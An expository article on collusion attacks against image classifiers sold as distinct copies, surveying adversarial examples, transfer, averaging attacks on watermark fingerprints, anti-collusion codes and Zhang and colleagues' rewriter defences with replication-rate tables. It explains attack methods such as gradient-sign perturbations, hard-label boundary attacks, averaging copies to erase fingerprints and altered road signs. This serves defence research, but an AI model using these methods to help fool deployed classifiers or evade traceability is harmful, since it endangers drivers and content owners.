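# Collusion attacks on classifiers: combining several copies of a model to evade its decision

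## Why a classifier is handed out in different copies, and what colluders want

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "stop sign" or "speed limit 50", or faces into "real" or "fake". If a company sells the same classifier to a thousand customers, an input that fools one customer's copy fools all the others. One remedy is to give each customer a slightly different copy, so that an input that fools one copy will probably not fool another. In a collusion attack, someone obtains several of these copies and uses them together to find the errors they have in common, in the hope that a copy the attacker doesn't have will make the same errors. The literature on these defenses and attacks is small, and most of its experiments use image classifiers.

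### Scores, boundaries and adversarial examples

An image classifier is usually a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs one score per class. The program then reports the class with the highest score, an operation called argmax. If a picture scores 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "yield" and 0.03 for "speed limit 50", the program reports "stop". It also reports "stop" if the scores are 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell these cases apart, although in the second a tiny change to the picture would produce an error.

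With only two classes, a classifier can decide by comparing a single score with a threshold. The detectors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) estimate the probability that a face is fake and label it fake if the estimate reaches a chosen threshold.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so each possible image can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's answer changes, where the two highest scores tie or a single score equals its threshold. Even a tiny change to an image flips the answer if it crosses the boundary.

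An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in just such a way as to cross the boundary and get a wrong class. With full knowledge of a network this is easy. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which a small change most increases the network's error, and then moves every value a little in that direction. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, is one line:

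x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where x is the original picture, J measures how wrong the network's answer is, and ε is the size of the step. Mamede and colleagues let their attacks shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Two stronger attacks than the one-line version, each with full knowledge of the detector, then got over 99% of the previously detected fakes past it on average.

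An adversarial example usually has a neighbourhood of others around it in the input space. The parts of the space that a given copy misclassifies are that copy's adversarial regions. Two copies can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still have quite different adversarial regions, and the idea of handing out different copies depends on this difference.

### Why one model's errors are often another's

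An adversarial example made on one model may also fool a second model that the attacker has never seen, which is called transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists the explanations researchers have offered, and several apply directly to copies. One is that the gradients of the two models point in similar directions, so a step that crosses one model's boundary tends to cross the other's. Another is that adversarial regions are large, and models with the same task have regions that partly overlap. A third is that models learn faint patterns in the training data that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse, and two models with the same data are likely to learn some of the same patterns. These explanations probably describe one phenomenon at different levels, and each suggests that closely related models should share more errors.

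Mamede and colleagues built 60 deepfake detectors by combining six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They made adversarial examples on each detector and tested them on all the others. They used two attacks: AutoAttack, a standard set of methods, and one that optimised its changes to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the two detectors shared a feature and the other measured features were matched.

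| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | Attack built to survive small distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

No pair in this experiment shared all three, because the team trained each combination only once. Copies of a single original model share all three, so they should have more errors in common than almost any pair in the study.

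Attacks can also transfer between copies with different architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between smaller and larger members of one architecture family, which learn very similar features. A seller who makes the original model harder to fool may also make its remaining errors more widely shared. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), classifiers trained on adversarial examples became sensitive in the same parts of the input, even across different architectures. An ordinary attack transferred among them about as well as one designed for transfer. Transfer among ordinary classifiers stayed weak in the same test.

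Over all pairs of detectors, Mamede and colleagues found that transfer succeeded only 7% of the time with AutoAttack and 20% with the other attack. But when they counted a fake as successful if any version of it, made on any other detector with either attack, got past the target, the figure rose to 96%. It was still 64% after they excluded every source detector that had the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. So a version that works on the target usually exists, and the difficulty is knowing which one it is. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will transfer to an unseen model. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who gets only one try, and extra copies of the model help the attacker judge which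 example will work.

### The seller, the buyers and the road sign

The standard setting comes from *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023). A seller trains a classifier, the original model, and supplies it to many buyers, either inside a device such as a car or as an online service. One buyer is malicious and wants another buyer's classifier to make a mistake.

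Suppose a car uses the classifier to read road signs. Finding an adversarial example takes many trials, and Zhang and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a plausible number. For each trial, the attacker has to start the car, feed a crafted input to its sensors and watch what happens, perhaps with some parts removed. This is impractical on a stranger's car, but attackers can take their time with their own. Once they find an alteration that works, they put it on a real sign and wait for the victim to drive past.

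This is a replication attack: the attacker finds an adversarial example on their own copy and presents it to a fresh copy, one they have not probed. In symbols, with M for the victim's copy, the attack succeeds if

argmax M(x′) ≠ argmax M(x)

while x′ stays close to x. Any wrong class will do. An attacker who needs one particular wrong class, say "speed limit 80" in place of "stop", has a harder job. The replication rate is the share of the examples that fool the attacker's copy which also fool the fresh one. If 200 altered signs fool the attacker's car and 20 of those fool the victim's, the rate is 10%. The 180 failures count against the attacker, who has only one or a few chances to show the victim anything.

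If the copies are identical, an adversarial example that fools one fools them all, because the same input produces the same scores and the same answer. This is the only reason to make the copies differ. Preventing adversarial examples has proved very hard, so the seller settles for making them less likely to work on other copies. An attacker can still fool the classifier in their own car but can't count on fooling the one in yours. The seller can produce the differences by training the model again with different random choices, or by adding a component that a secret seed controls.

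The road sign example is realistic in that classifiers do misread altered signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stuck two printed bars on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 m. Four classifiers without the paper's defence read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases.

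Attacks on sign recognition are less effective on real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks meant to hide a sign from a car on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and vehicle, 28 had no effect, although some functions of some cars did fail every time. One likely reason is that once such a car has recognised a sign, it retains the result until it has passed the sign, so a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise read the sign correctly.

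That result is less reassuring for the seller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues made their stickers on publicly available models and hoped they would also work on an unknown system. A malicious buyer owns the same product as the victim and can develop the sticker on it, memory included. The memory also helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since a single misreading is then enough. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% success with patterns of this kind on the commercial systems of two car brands. These patterns resemble logos or graffiti and leave existing signs alone, so the attack is related but different. None of these road tests compared different copies of one model, so the road sign is best taken as an illustration of who can probe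 which system.

### What several copies add

Some of a copy's adversarial regions come from the original model and survive in every copy, while others come from the changes the seller made to distinguish that copy. *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) uses this division in one of its models of the attack. An adversarial example from a shared region fools every copy, but one from a region specific to the attacker's copy fools only that copy, unless another copy's regions happen to overlap with it.

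With a single copy, the attacker cannot tell which sort of example they have found, because the car misreads the sign either way. They can check by showing the altered sign to a second copy. If the second copy reads it correctly, the error was specific to the first copy, and the attacker can discard the example without trying it on the victim. If the second copy also misreads it, the example is more likely to fool the victim's copy. Colluders therefore want to keep the errors that come from the original model and discard those specific to individual copies.

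A collusion attack is a replication attack that uses several copies together in this way. The colluders may screen finished examples as just described, or they may combine the copies during the search itself. One person can carry out the attack alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider a buyer who purchases or subscribes under several names, and they treat this as equivalent to several real buyers pooling their copies. A thief who breaks in more than once and steals a different version of the model each time is in a similar position. The cost of getting several copies varies widely. Buying ten cars to attack a road-sign classifier is expensive, while ten subscriptions to an online service may not be.

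In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) use "collusion" more broadly, for adversaries with different aims who coordinate so that the results of one attack improve another. For instance, someone searching for adversarial examples might sell their queries and the model's answers to someone who wants to build an imitation of the model. These two adversaries need only one model, whereas colluders in the narrower sense hold several copies and share a single aim.

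### What the colluders can see

How much colluders can do with their copies depends on what they can see of them. With hard-label access, they can submit inputs and see only the predicted class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues assume that an ordinary buyer has this kind of access, with the model running on the seller's server or inside tamper-resistant hardware and returning a label such as "stop" without a score. The buyer may know how the seller trained the model and makes the copies, but not the training data or the secret seeds.

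Returning only hard labels protects a classifier less than it seems to, because the boundary attack, which Zhang and colleagues tested, works without scores or gradients. It starts with an image so heavily altered that the classifier already mislabels it, then moves step by step back towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified. This takes many queries, which a seller can cap, but Zhang and colleagues consider about a million feasible.

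Colluders with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's parameters, can compute gradients directly and average their copies' scores, which they cannot do with labels alone. Someone who steals the model file has this access from the start. A buyer would have to reconstruct the parameters from queries, for which published methods exist. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access when testing collusion, even though their ordinary buyer sees only labels. They regard the result as a bound on what a buyer could achieve after a successful reconstruction.

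## How averaging defeats watermarks in images and video

Owners of films and pictures faced colluding buyers before sellers of classifiers did. To trace a leak, an owner can hide a different mark in each buyer's copy, too faint for a viewer to notice, and search for these marks, called fingerprints, when a pirated copy appears. Colluding buyers respond by averaging their copies pixel by pixel. The average preserves the picture, which is the same in every copy, but each fingerprint becomes fainter because it is in only one copy. Zhang and colleagues compare collusion between classifier copies to this attack, and one of their methods for making copies uses watermark decoders.

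### What averaging leaves behind

Treat a picture as a list x of n numbers. Buyer j receives

y_j = x + s_j

where s_j is the buyer's mark, a list of n small numbers. The sum of their squares is the mark's energy, E, and √E is the distance between the marked picture and the unmarked one. Suppose all the marks have the same energy and the owner draws them independently at random, with positive and negative values equally likely. If you multiply two different marks position by position and add up the products, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For simplicity, take them to cancel exactly, which makes the marks orthogonal.

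When K colluders average their copies, they get

ȳ = x + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Averaging K copies reduces each mark's amplitude to 1/K of its original value and its energy from E to E/K². The K weakened marks together have energy K × E/K² = E/K, so the averaged picture is √(E/K) away from the unmarked one, while each copy is √E away. The pirates therefore get a better picture than any of them bought, as *On Anti-Collusion Codes and Detection Algorithms for Multimedia Fingerprinting* also notes.

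To find the culprits, the owner subtracts the original picture from the pirated one and compares what remains with each buyer's mark. Multiplying the remainder by s₁ position by position and adding up gives E/K, since the products with all the other marks cancel. A normalised detector then divides by the lengths of both lists, so that the score doesn't depend on how strong the remainder is overall:

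(E/K) / (√(E/K) × √E) = 1/√K

This falls more slowly than the amplitude because the remainder is also shorter, and dividing by its length offsets part of the loss.

A real pirated copy also contains noise, either from compression or added deliberately by the pirates. If the noise has energy N, the score becomes 1/√(K + K²N/E), which falls almost as fast as 1/K when there are many colluders. An owner who no longer has the original cannot subtract it, so the picture itself acts as noise and usually contributes far more than the marks do.

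The table gives the values for one, four and sixteen copies. Distances are in units of √E, and the noise in the third row has the same energy as one mark.

| | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of each colluder's mark | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Normalised score, no noise | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Normalised score, with noise | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Distance from the unmarked picture, no noise | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
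| Distance from a colluder's mark, no noise | 0 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Distance from an innocent buyer's mark, no noise | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.03 |

The last two rows use formulas from *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, by Trappe, Wu and Liu. The mixture of marks is at a distance of √(E(K−1)/K) from each colluder's mark and √(E(K+1)/K) from everyone else's. With sixteen colluders, the two distances are nearly equal. The colluders could weight their copies unequally, but whoever contributed the largest share would run the largest risk of being identified. Trappe and colleagues report that, under realistic assumptions about the detector, equal weights are the fairest choice.

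The score needed to accuse someone depends on n. An innocent buyer's mark also matches the remainder slightly by chance, and these chance scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.032 with 1,000 components. Four colluders who add noise score 0.22, which is seven standard deviations above zero, so the owner can accuse them safely. With sixteen colluders and noise, the score of 0.06 is less than two standard deviations above zero, and more than twenty of a thousand innocent buyers would score as high by chance. Without the noise, the sixteen would score 0.25 and the owner would catch them easily, so careful pirates add a little noise after averaging their copies.

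### Spread-spectrum marks and the limit on them

The best-known marks of this kind come from Cox, Kilian, Leighton and Shamoon (1997), in *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia*. They draw each mark from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and spread it over many components that matter to how the picture looks. A component is usually the strength of a pattern of light and dark across the image, rather than a single pixel. Each change is too small to see, and a pirate who tries to erase these components spoils the picture. The term "spread spectrum" comes from radio, where a sender can hide a signal by spreading it thinly over many frequencies.

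Drawing the mark from a normal distribution makes it harder for colluders to remove. If the owner instead added or subtracted the same amount a at every component, colluders with five copies would see both versions of a given component with probability 15/16, and the midpoint between the two is exactly the original value. A handful of copies would therefore erase nearly the whole mark. With normally distributed marks, the highest and lowest values lie at irregular distances from the original, so their midpoint is only an estimate of it.

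Kilian, Shamoon and colleagues (1998), in *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks*, proved that with such marks, colluders need at least on the order of √(n / ln m) copies to have a real chance of erasing any mark, where m is the number of copies the owner has distributed. A rough calculation gives the same growth. With noise as strong as one mark, each of K colluders scores about 1/K, which is √n/K standard deviations. The luckiest of m innocent buyers scores about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. The two become equal at

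K = √(n / (2 ln m))

For 1,000 components and 1,000 buyers, this is between eight and nine colluders. Making the mark a hundred times longer raises the number only tenfold.

Ergun, Kilian and Kumar (1999), in *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks*, showed that a cleverer mark can't do much better, at least when damage to a picture is measured by ordinary distance, as above. Their attack is the one just described, which averages the copies and then adds normally distributed noise to each component. The noise can be weak enough that the result is hardly further from the original than the owner allowed a marked copy to be.

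The proof works by swapping one colluder. Suppose the owner's detector catches some member of a group of t colluders reasonably often. At least one member, say Alice, must receive at least 1/t of these accusations. If someone outside the group replaces Alice and the copies are averaged again, the new average differs from the old one by at most 1/t of the distance between two marked copies. When t is large, the noise hides a shift this small, so the detector will still accuse Alice some of the time, even though her copy was not in the second average. An owner who wants to catch groups of this size therefore has to accept sometimes accusing innocent people.

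The argument does not depend on how the marks work, so it applies to every scheme within the model, including secret ones. The pirates only need to choose a suitable noise level. The number of copies they need is proportional to √(n / ln n), where n is the number of components. This expression equals 33 for ten thousand components and 269 for a million, and it is multiplied by a constant that depends on how much noise the pirates tolerate and how reliably they want to escape.

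These figures only approximate the number of colluders needed. The theorem applies to detectors that succeed with a probability above roughly 2/√(ln n), which is still 0.66 for ten thousand components. It also guarantees only that the rate of false accusations shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, so the rate can still be very small. The theorem is strongest on how the number of colluders needed grows with n, where it matches the lower bound of Kilian and colleagues to within a constant factor, provided the number of buyers does not exceed some fixed power of n. Ergun and colleagues also concede that distance is not always a good measure of how a picture looks.

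They are right to put so much weight on false accusations, because an owner who wrongly accuses someone 1% of the time may never be able to accuse anyone credibly again. Missing most pirates is less damaging, since catching even one in ten may still deter some of the others.

Later designs are meant to keep the marks from overlapping. *Practical Deep Dispersed Watermarking with Synchronization and Fusion* (2023) places the message in scattered blocks of the image, so that the marked blocks of two copies rarely coincide. In the paper's experiment, which combined two copies by taking the mean, minimum or maximum at each point, the decoder still recovered close to 100% of the message bits. Scattering removes the interference between marks, but averaging still dilutes them, because a block marked in only one of K copies keeps 1/K of that mark's amplitude.

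### Codes that survive collusion

In a second line of work, researchers treat the fingerprint as a string of bits, like a serial number, and study which strings the owner should hand out. Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, observe that buyers can compare their copies and find where they differ. Those places must belong to the fingerprint, and the colluders can set them however they like. Where all their copies agree, the colluders cannot tell fingerprint from content. The marking assumption is that they therefore leave these positions unchanged.

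Ordinary serial numbers fail under this assumption. If two colluders have the fingerprints 10110 and 10011, which differ in the third and fifth positions, they can produce 10010 or 10111 as easily as their own numbers. If the owner has given 10010 to another buyer, the owner will blame that buyer.

Boneh and Shaw's remedy is a longer, randomised code, in which the colluders' choices at the visible positions almost never hide every colluder or frame an outsider. Trappe and colleagues put the code's length on the order of log⁴m × log²(1/δ) bits for m buyers, where δ is the chance of a wrong decision. For 1,024 buyers and a δ of 1/1,024, using base-2 logarithms, that is 10,000 × 100, or a million bits before constant factors, and few pictures can hide that many reliably.

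*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) cut the code length to roughly its square root. Tardos's code needs on the order of K² log(m/δ) bits to catch one of up to K colluders. The owner chooses a secret probability for each position, then gives each buyer a 1 there with that probability. When a pirated copy appears, the owner scores every buyer by comparing their bits with the copy's. Sharing a bit that few buyers have raises the score a lot, sharing a common one raises it a little, and a mismatch lowers it.

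The K² comes from how these scores grow. An innocent buyer's score varies randomly, typically ending about √L from zero after L positions. The colluders' combined score grows in proportion to L whatever they do at the visible positions, because every bit in the pirated copy came from one of them. Each colluder's average share is therefore proportional to L/K. For L/K to exceed √L, the length L has to exceed K². The logarithm accounts for the risk that one of many innocent buyers gets an unusually high score by chance. Doubling the number of colluders quadruples the required length, while going from a thousand buyers to a million, at an error chance of 1 in 1,000, increases it by only half.

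Tardos also proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor, for reasonable error probabilities. The constant still matters in practice, and Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* cut it by a factor of about four by analyzing the same scheme more carefully. Since the code length grows as K², a code of length n can resist about √n colluders. Bit strings and spread-spectrum marks therefore have nearly the same weakness, although the two models let the pirates do different things.

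### A code for seven buyers

Trappe and colleagues designed a code to counter averaging. The owner prepares a set of orthogonal hidden signals, one for each position in a codeword, and gives each buyer a different codeword. The owner adds a signal to the buyer's copy if the codeword has a 1 at that position and subtracts it if the codeword has a 0. If all the colluders have a 1 at some position, the average contains that signal at full strength, but if they disagree, the signal is weaker or disappears. The owner reads full-strength signals as 1 and everything else as 0, which gives the logical AND of the colluders' codewords. In an anti-collusion code, every group of up to k buyers has a different AND, and none of these ANDs is all zeros.

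Here is a code for seven buyers that identifies up to two colluders:

| Buyer | Codeword |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 1100110 |
| 7 | 1110001 |

The code is built from a balanced block design, in this case seven groups of three positions in which every pair of positions occurs together in exactly one group. Each buyer's codeword has zeros at the three positions of one group, and any two buyers share exactly one zero position.

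Suppose buyers 1 and 2 average their copies. With +1 for an added signal and −1 for a subtracted one, the seven strengths are

buyer 1: −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1
buyer 2: −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1
average: −1, 0, 0, 0, +1, 0, +1

Only positions 5 and 7 are at full strength, so the owner reads 0000101. The owner first rules out everyone with a 0 in position 5, which leaves buyers 1, 2, 5 and 6. Buyers 5 and 6 have a 0 in position 7, so only buyers 1 and 2 remain. The code matches each of the 21 possible pairs of buyers to a different one of the 21 ways to place two 1s in seven positions, so no other pair produces this result. A single pirate would leave four 1s instead of two.

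The code cannot reliably identify three colluders. If buyers 1, 2 and 4 average their copies, only position 7 still holds a 1, which fits any three of buyers 1, 2, 4 and 7. If buyers 1, 2 and 3 average theirs, no 1s remain, and the owner learns nothing about who took part.

Seven signals for seven buyers is as many as giving each buyer a separate signal, but larger codes need fewer signals than buyers. Sixteen signals can serve 20 buyers and identify up to three colluders. If the owner expects at most two colluders, 79 signals are enough for 1,027 buyers. For a fixed number of colluders, the number of signals grows only as the square root of the number of buyers.

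The code can be this short partly because it assumes that pirates average their copies and can't find and rewrite individual hidden signals. Under Boneh and Shaw's rules, buyers 1 and 2 could choose any values for the positions where they differ and produce 0110101. No buyer has 1s in all four of those places, so the owner's procedure would clear everyone, including the pair. They couldn't frame anyone, because positions 5 and 7 would still clear the other five buyers.

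Noise also makes the code harder to read, because the owner has to tell a strength of 1 from the next possible value, (K−2)/K. The gap between them is 2/K, so it shrinks from 1 with two colluders to 0.67 with three. Trappe and colleagues simulated the sixteen-signal code with three randomly chosen colluders and artificial pictures made of 10,000 random numbers. Raising the threshold for reading a 1 caught more colluders but also left more innocent buyers under suspicion. The procedure starts by suspecting everyone and clears people only when it reads a 1, so a higher threshold clears fewer colluders and fewer innocent buyers. *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia*, the longer paper by Trappe, Wu and colleagues (2003), adds experiments with real images.

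### Catching pirates and stopping them

With any of these codes, the averaged film still plays as well as the copies the pirates bought. Ergun and colleagues contrast tracing with a more ambitious use of watermarks, in which players and copying machines check for a hidden "do not copy" signal and do not work if they find it. They knew of no such scheme that had survived a serious attack. Tracing is easier, but it protects the film only by making people afraid to leak it.

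The seller of a classifier could also use tracing, and *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) puts Tardos codes into the weights of neural networks for this purpose. But the seller in the road-sign example wants the victim's car to read the sign correctly, and identifying the colluders after the car has missed a stop sign doesn't achieve that. Averaging copies of the classifier weakens the changes that distinguish them and produces a model closer to the original, with the errors that every copy inherits. The colluders can keep this average to themselves and use it only to design the altered sign.

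Preventing the attack is probably harder than tracing it, even with the same number of copies. An owner looking for a pirate can add up faint traces over thousands of components, so a mark at a sixteenth of its strength may still be enough to identify one. But a change meant to mislead the colluders' search must still be strong enough after averaging to affect the particular picture they are working on.

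## The first collusion attack on classifier copies

In the 2023 paper that the road-sign example comes from, Zhang and colleagues also tested their defence against colluding buyers. They knew of no existing collusion attack on classifier copies, so they designed one. An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (Zhang, Tann and Chang, 2021), includes several experiments that the 2023 version omits.

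### Training a new classifier for every buyer

In independent training, the seller retrains the classifier for each buyer and changes only the random choices, such as the order of the training pictures and how each one is cropped. The copies are about equally accurate, and their adversarial regions overlap only partly. But the procedure does not push those regions apart, so the seller can't be sure the overlap will be small.

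Joint training does make the models differ more. Zhang and colleagues cite Jalwana and colleagues, who trained two models together so that their gradients would be at right angles, and Abdelnabi and Fritz, who trained six together with a penalty for adversarial examples that transferred between them. But the training has to separate every pair of models, and while six models make 15 pairs, a thousand would make 499,500. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest keeping a small pool on a server and choosing a model from it at random for each user. With six models, the attacker would still get the victim's model one time in six, which Zhang and colleagues consider too often.

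The paper's own method doesn't require training each copy separately. A component called a rewriter, set by a secret seed, turns the original model into a distinct copy. The seller trains one classifier and picks a new seed for each buyer, making as many copies as needed.

### Adding a second set of scores

The main kind of rewriter adds its own scores to those of the original model:

M_i(x) = (M(x) + A_i(x)) / ‖M(x) + A_i(x)‖₁

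M(x) is the original model's list of scores for the picture x, one per class, and A_i(x) is a second list of the same length that depends on buyer i's seed. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the combined scores. Dividing by it makes the new scores add up to 1 and never changes which class has the highest score.

Suppose the original model gives a picture scores of 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "yield" and 0.03 for "speed limit 50", and the component adds 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20. The sums are 1.00, 0.47 and 0.23, so the copy still outputs "stop". If the original scores were 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19, the sums would be 0.51, 0.80 and 0.39, and the copy would output "yield". The component therefore changes the answer mainly when the original model's top scores are close, which is rare for ordinary pictures.

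An attacker's search is much easier to disturb because it follows slopes. If the original model's score for "stop" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the picture moves a distance of 1 through the input space, the slope is 0.8. A bump only 0.2 high that rises over a distance of 0.02 has a slope of 10, so an attacker who always follows the steepest slope will head for the bump. An artificial feature of this kind is called an attractor. It creates an adversarial region in one copy, but an example the attacker finds there probably won't fool another copy whose attractors are elsewhere.

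Attractors were first used to detect attacks on a single model, by drawing the attacker's search to places where the owner could recognise the result. With many copies, the attractors only need to be in different places in each copy. The seller has to produce a great many sets of attractors with little effort, and uses watermarks to do this.

### Three rewriters

A watermark decoder's output rises as a picture matches a hidden mark more closely. Zhang and colleagues give every class its own mark, so an attacker who alters a picture to raise its "yield" score also makes it match the "yield" mark more closely, without knowing the mark exists.

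The spread-spectrum rewriter is the simpler of two built on decoders. For each class j, the seed generates a list m_j of random numbers, one for each value in the picture. The component multiplies the picture by this list position by position, adds up the products and scales the total by a constant A:

c_j = A (x · m_j)

It then adds c_j to the score for class j. This formula is weak because the slope of c_j is A times m_j for every picture, so the component tilts each class's score in one fixed direction and makes no separate bumps. Zhang and colleagues observe that the component injects very few attractors.

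Their second rewriter uses quantisation index modulation, or QIM, a watermarking method based on rounding numbers to a grid. Each class now has B random lists instead of one. For each class, the component

1. multiplies the picture by each list and adds up the products, which gives B numbers, y₁ to y_B;
2. measures how far each number is from the nearest point on a grid with spacing δ, and adds up these distances with fixed weights α_h;
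3. converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, with the smallest distance giving the highest score.

In symbols, the total distance for class j is

D_j = Σ_h α_h |y_h + δ/2 − δ · round(y_h/δ + ½)|

The grid points are at ±δ/2, ±3δ/2, ±5δ/2 and so on. With a spacing of 1 and a single list, a y of 3.5 is on the grid and scores 1. The score drops to 0.6 at 3.7 and to 0 at 4.0, then rises to 0.6 at 4.3 and back to 1 at 4.5. This sawtooth pattern repeats, so there is always a peak nearby, and a smaller δ makes the slopes steeper. The direction of the slope depends on which side of a peak each of the B numbers lies. One class can have as many as 2^B different slopes in different parts of the input space, whereas the spread-spectrum version has one.

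The permutation rewriter, which has no attractors, uses the seed to assign each class a random partner and ties their outputs together in the copy. A change that lowers the score for "stop" therefore also lowers its partner's score, which splits the attacker's effort between the two. In another copy, "stop" has a different partner, and the same change may not be enough to cross the boundary. When Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary model, the output for the correct class fell sharply and the others hardly changed. With the permutation rewriter, the partner's output fell almost as much as the correct class's.

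Before attacking the decoder-based copies, the researchers computed the gradients of two copies on each of 10,000 test pictures and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two independently trained models had fairly similar gradients on average, although the values varied widely. The values also varied widely for spread-spectrum copies of one original model, and for a small group of pictures they were close to 1, so the rewriter had almost no effect there. For QIM copies, nearly all the values were close to 0. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so the QIM component evidently determines the gradient almost everywhere, even though both copies contain the same original model.

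### What a lone attacker achieves

The experiments used VGG-19, a well-known image network, and two standard collections of small colour pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the original model was right 96.3% of the time on average and its QIM copies 94.5%, so the copies made about 50% more mistakes. On GTSRB, the figures were 95.8% and 95.3%. The other two rewriters reduced accuracy slightly more than QIM did.

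Zhang and colleagues then ran three attacks that use only the predicted class: the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA. The last two also move along the boundary, but they estimate its orientation from the predicted classes of many slightly altered pictures. With the settings in these tests, the boundary attack could make up to 125,000 trials per picture and HopSkipJump about 500,000, within the million that the team considers feasible.

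The table gives the replication rates in per cent, averaged over at least 90 pairs of attacker and victim. In the first four rows, the rewritten copies share one original model. In the last three, the seller trained a separate model for each copy before rewriting it.

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: boundary | CIFAR-10: HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10: GeoDA | GTSRB: boundary | GTSRB: HopSkipJump | GTSRB: GeoDA |
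|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Permutation | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Spread spectrum | 40.1 | 47.7 | 39.1 | 28.4 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| QIM | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Permutation and training | 5.4 | 4.5 | 13.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Spread spectrum and training | 5.2 | 4.5 | 21.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| QIM and training | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

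QIM does better than independent training in five of the six columns. In the sixth, GeoDA on traffic signs, the two methods are nearly level. The most striking difference is for HopSkipJump on traffic signs, with 0.5% against 7.0%. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 6.5%.) The other rewriters are much weaker when they are the only difference between copies. With spread spectrum, almost half of the HopSkipJump examples on CIFAR-10 worked on the other copy.

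QIM also made the boundary attack less successful on the attacker's own copy. The attack found an adversarial example for 59.1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 96.8% on independently trained models. HopSkipJump, by contrast, succeeded 97.5% of the time.

Rewriting also takes less computing and storage than training each copy independently. Training one VGG-19 took about 3,800 seconds on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor for data centres, and each independently trained copy took up 78 MB. A QIM copy needed 2 KB of extra storage and no training, though it added 0.4 milliseconds to a classification that otherwise took 3.5. For a thousand buyers, independent training would take 44 days on one such processor and 78 GB of storage. A carmaker could easily afford an hour of computing per car, so the saving matters more for cheap subscriptions and for much larger networks.

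### Small changes and larger ones

These replication rates come from attacks that search for the smallest change that works. The 2021 version also tested attacks that use a fixed amount of change, and the copies protected each other less well against these.

DeepFool uses gradients to find the nearest point across a model's decision boundary. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests on CIFAR-10, 4.1% of DeepFool's examples replicated between QIM copies of one original model, compared with 35.2% between independently trained models. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same amount. With a change of 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, 25.5% of its examples replicated between QIM copies and 74.9% between independently trained models. The team considered 0.03 the largest change that wasn't obvious to the eye.

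| CIFAR-10, 2021 version | Independent training | QIM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 35.2% | 4.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method, change of 0.03 | 74.9% | 25.5% |
| Fast gradient sign method, change of 0.10 | 95.1% | 93.2% |

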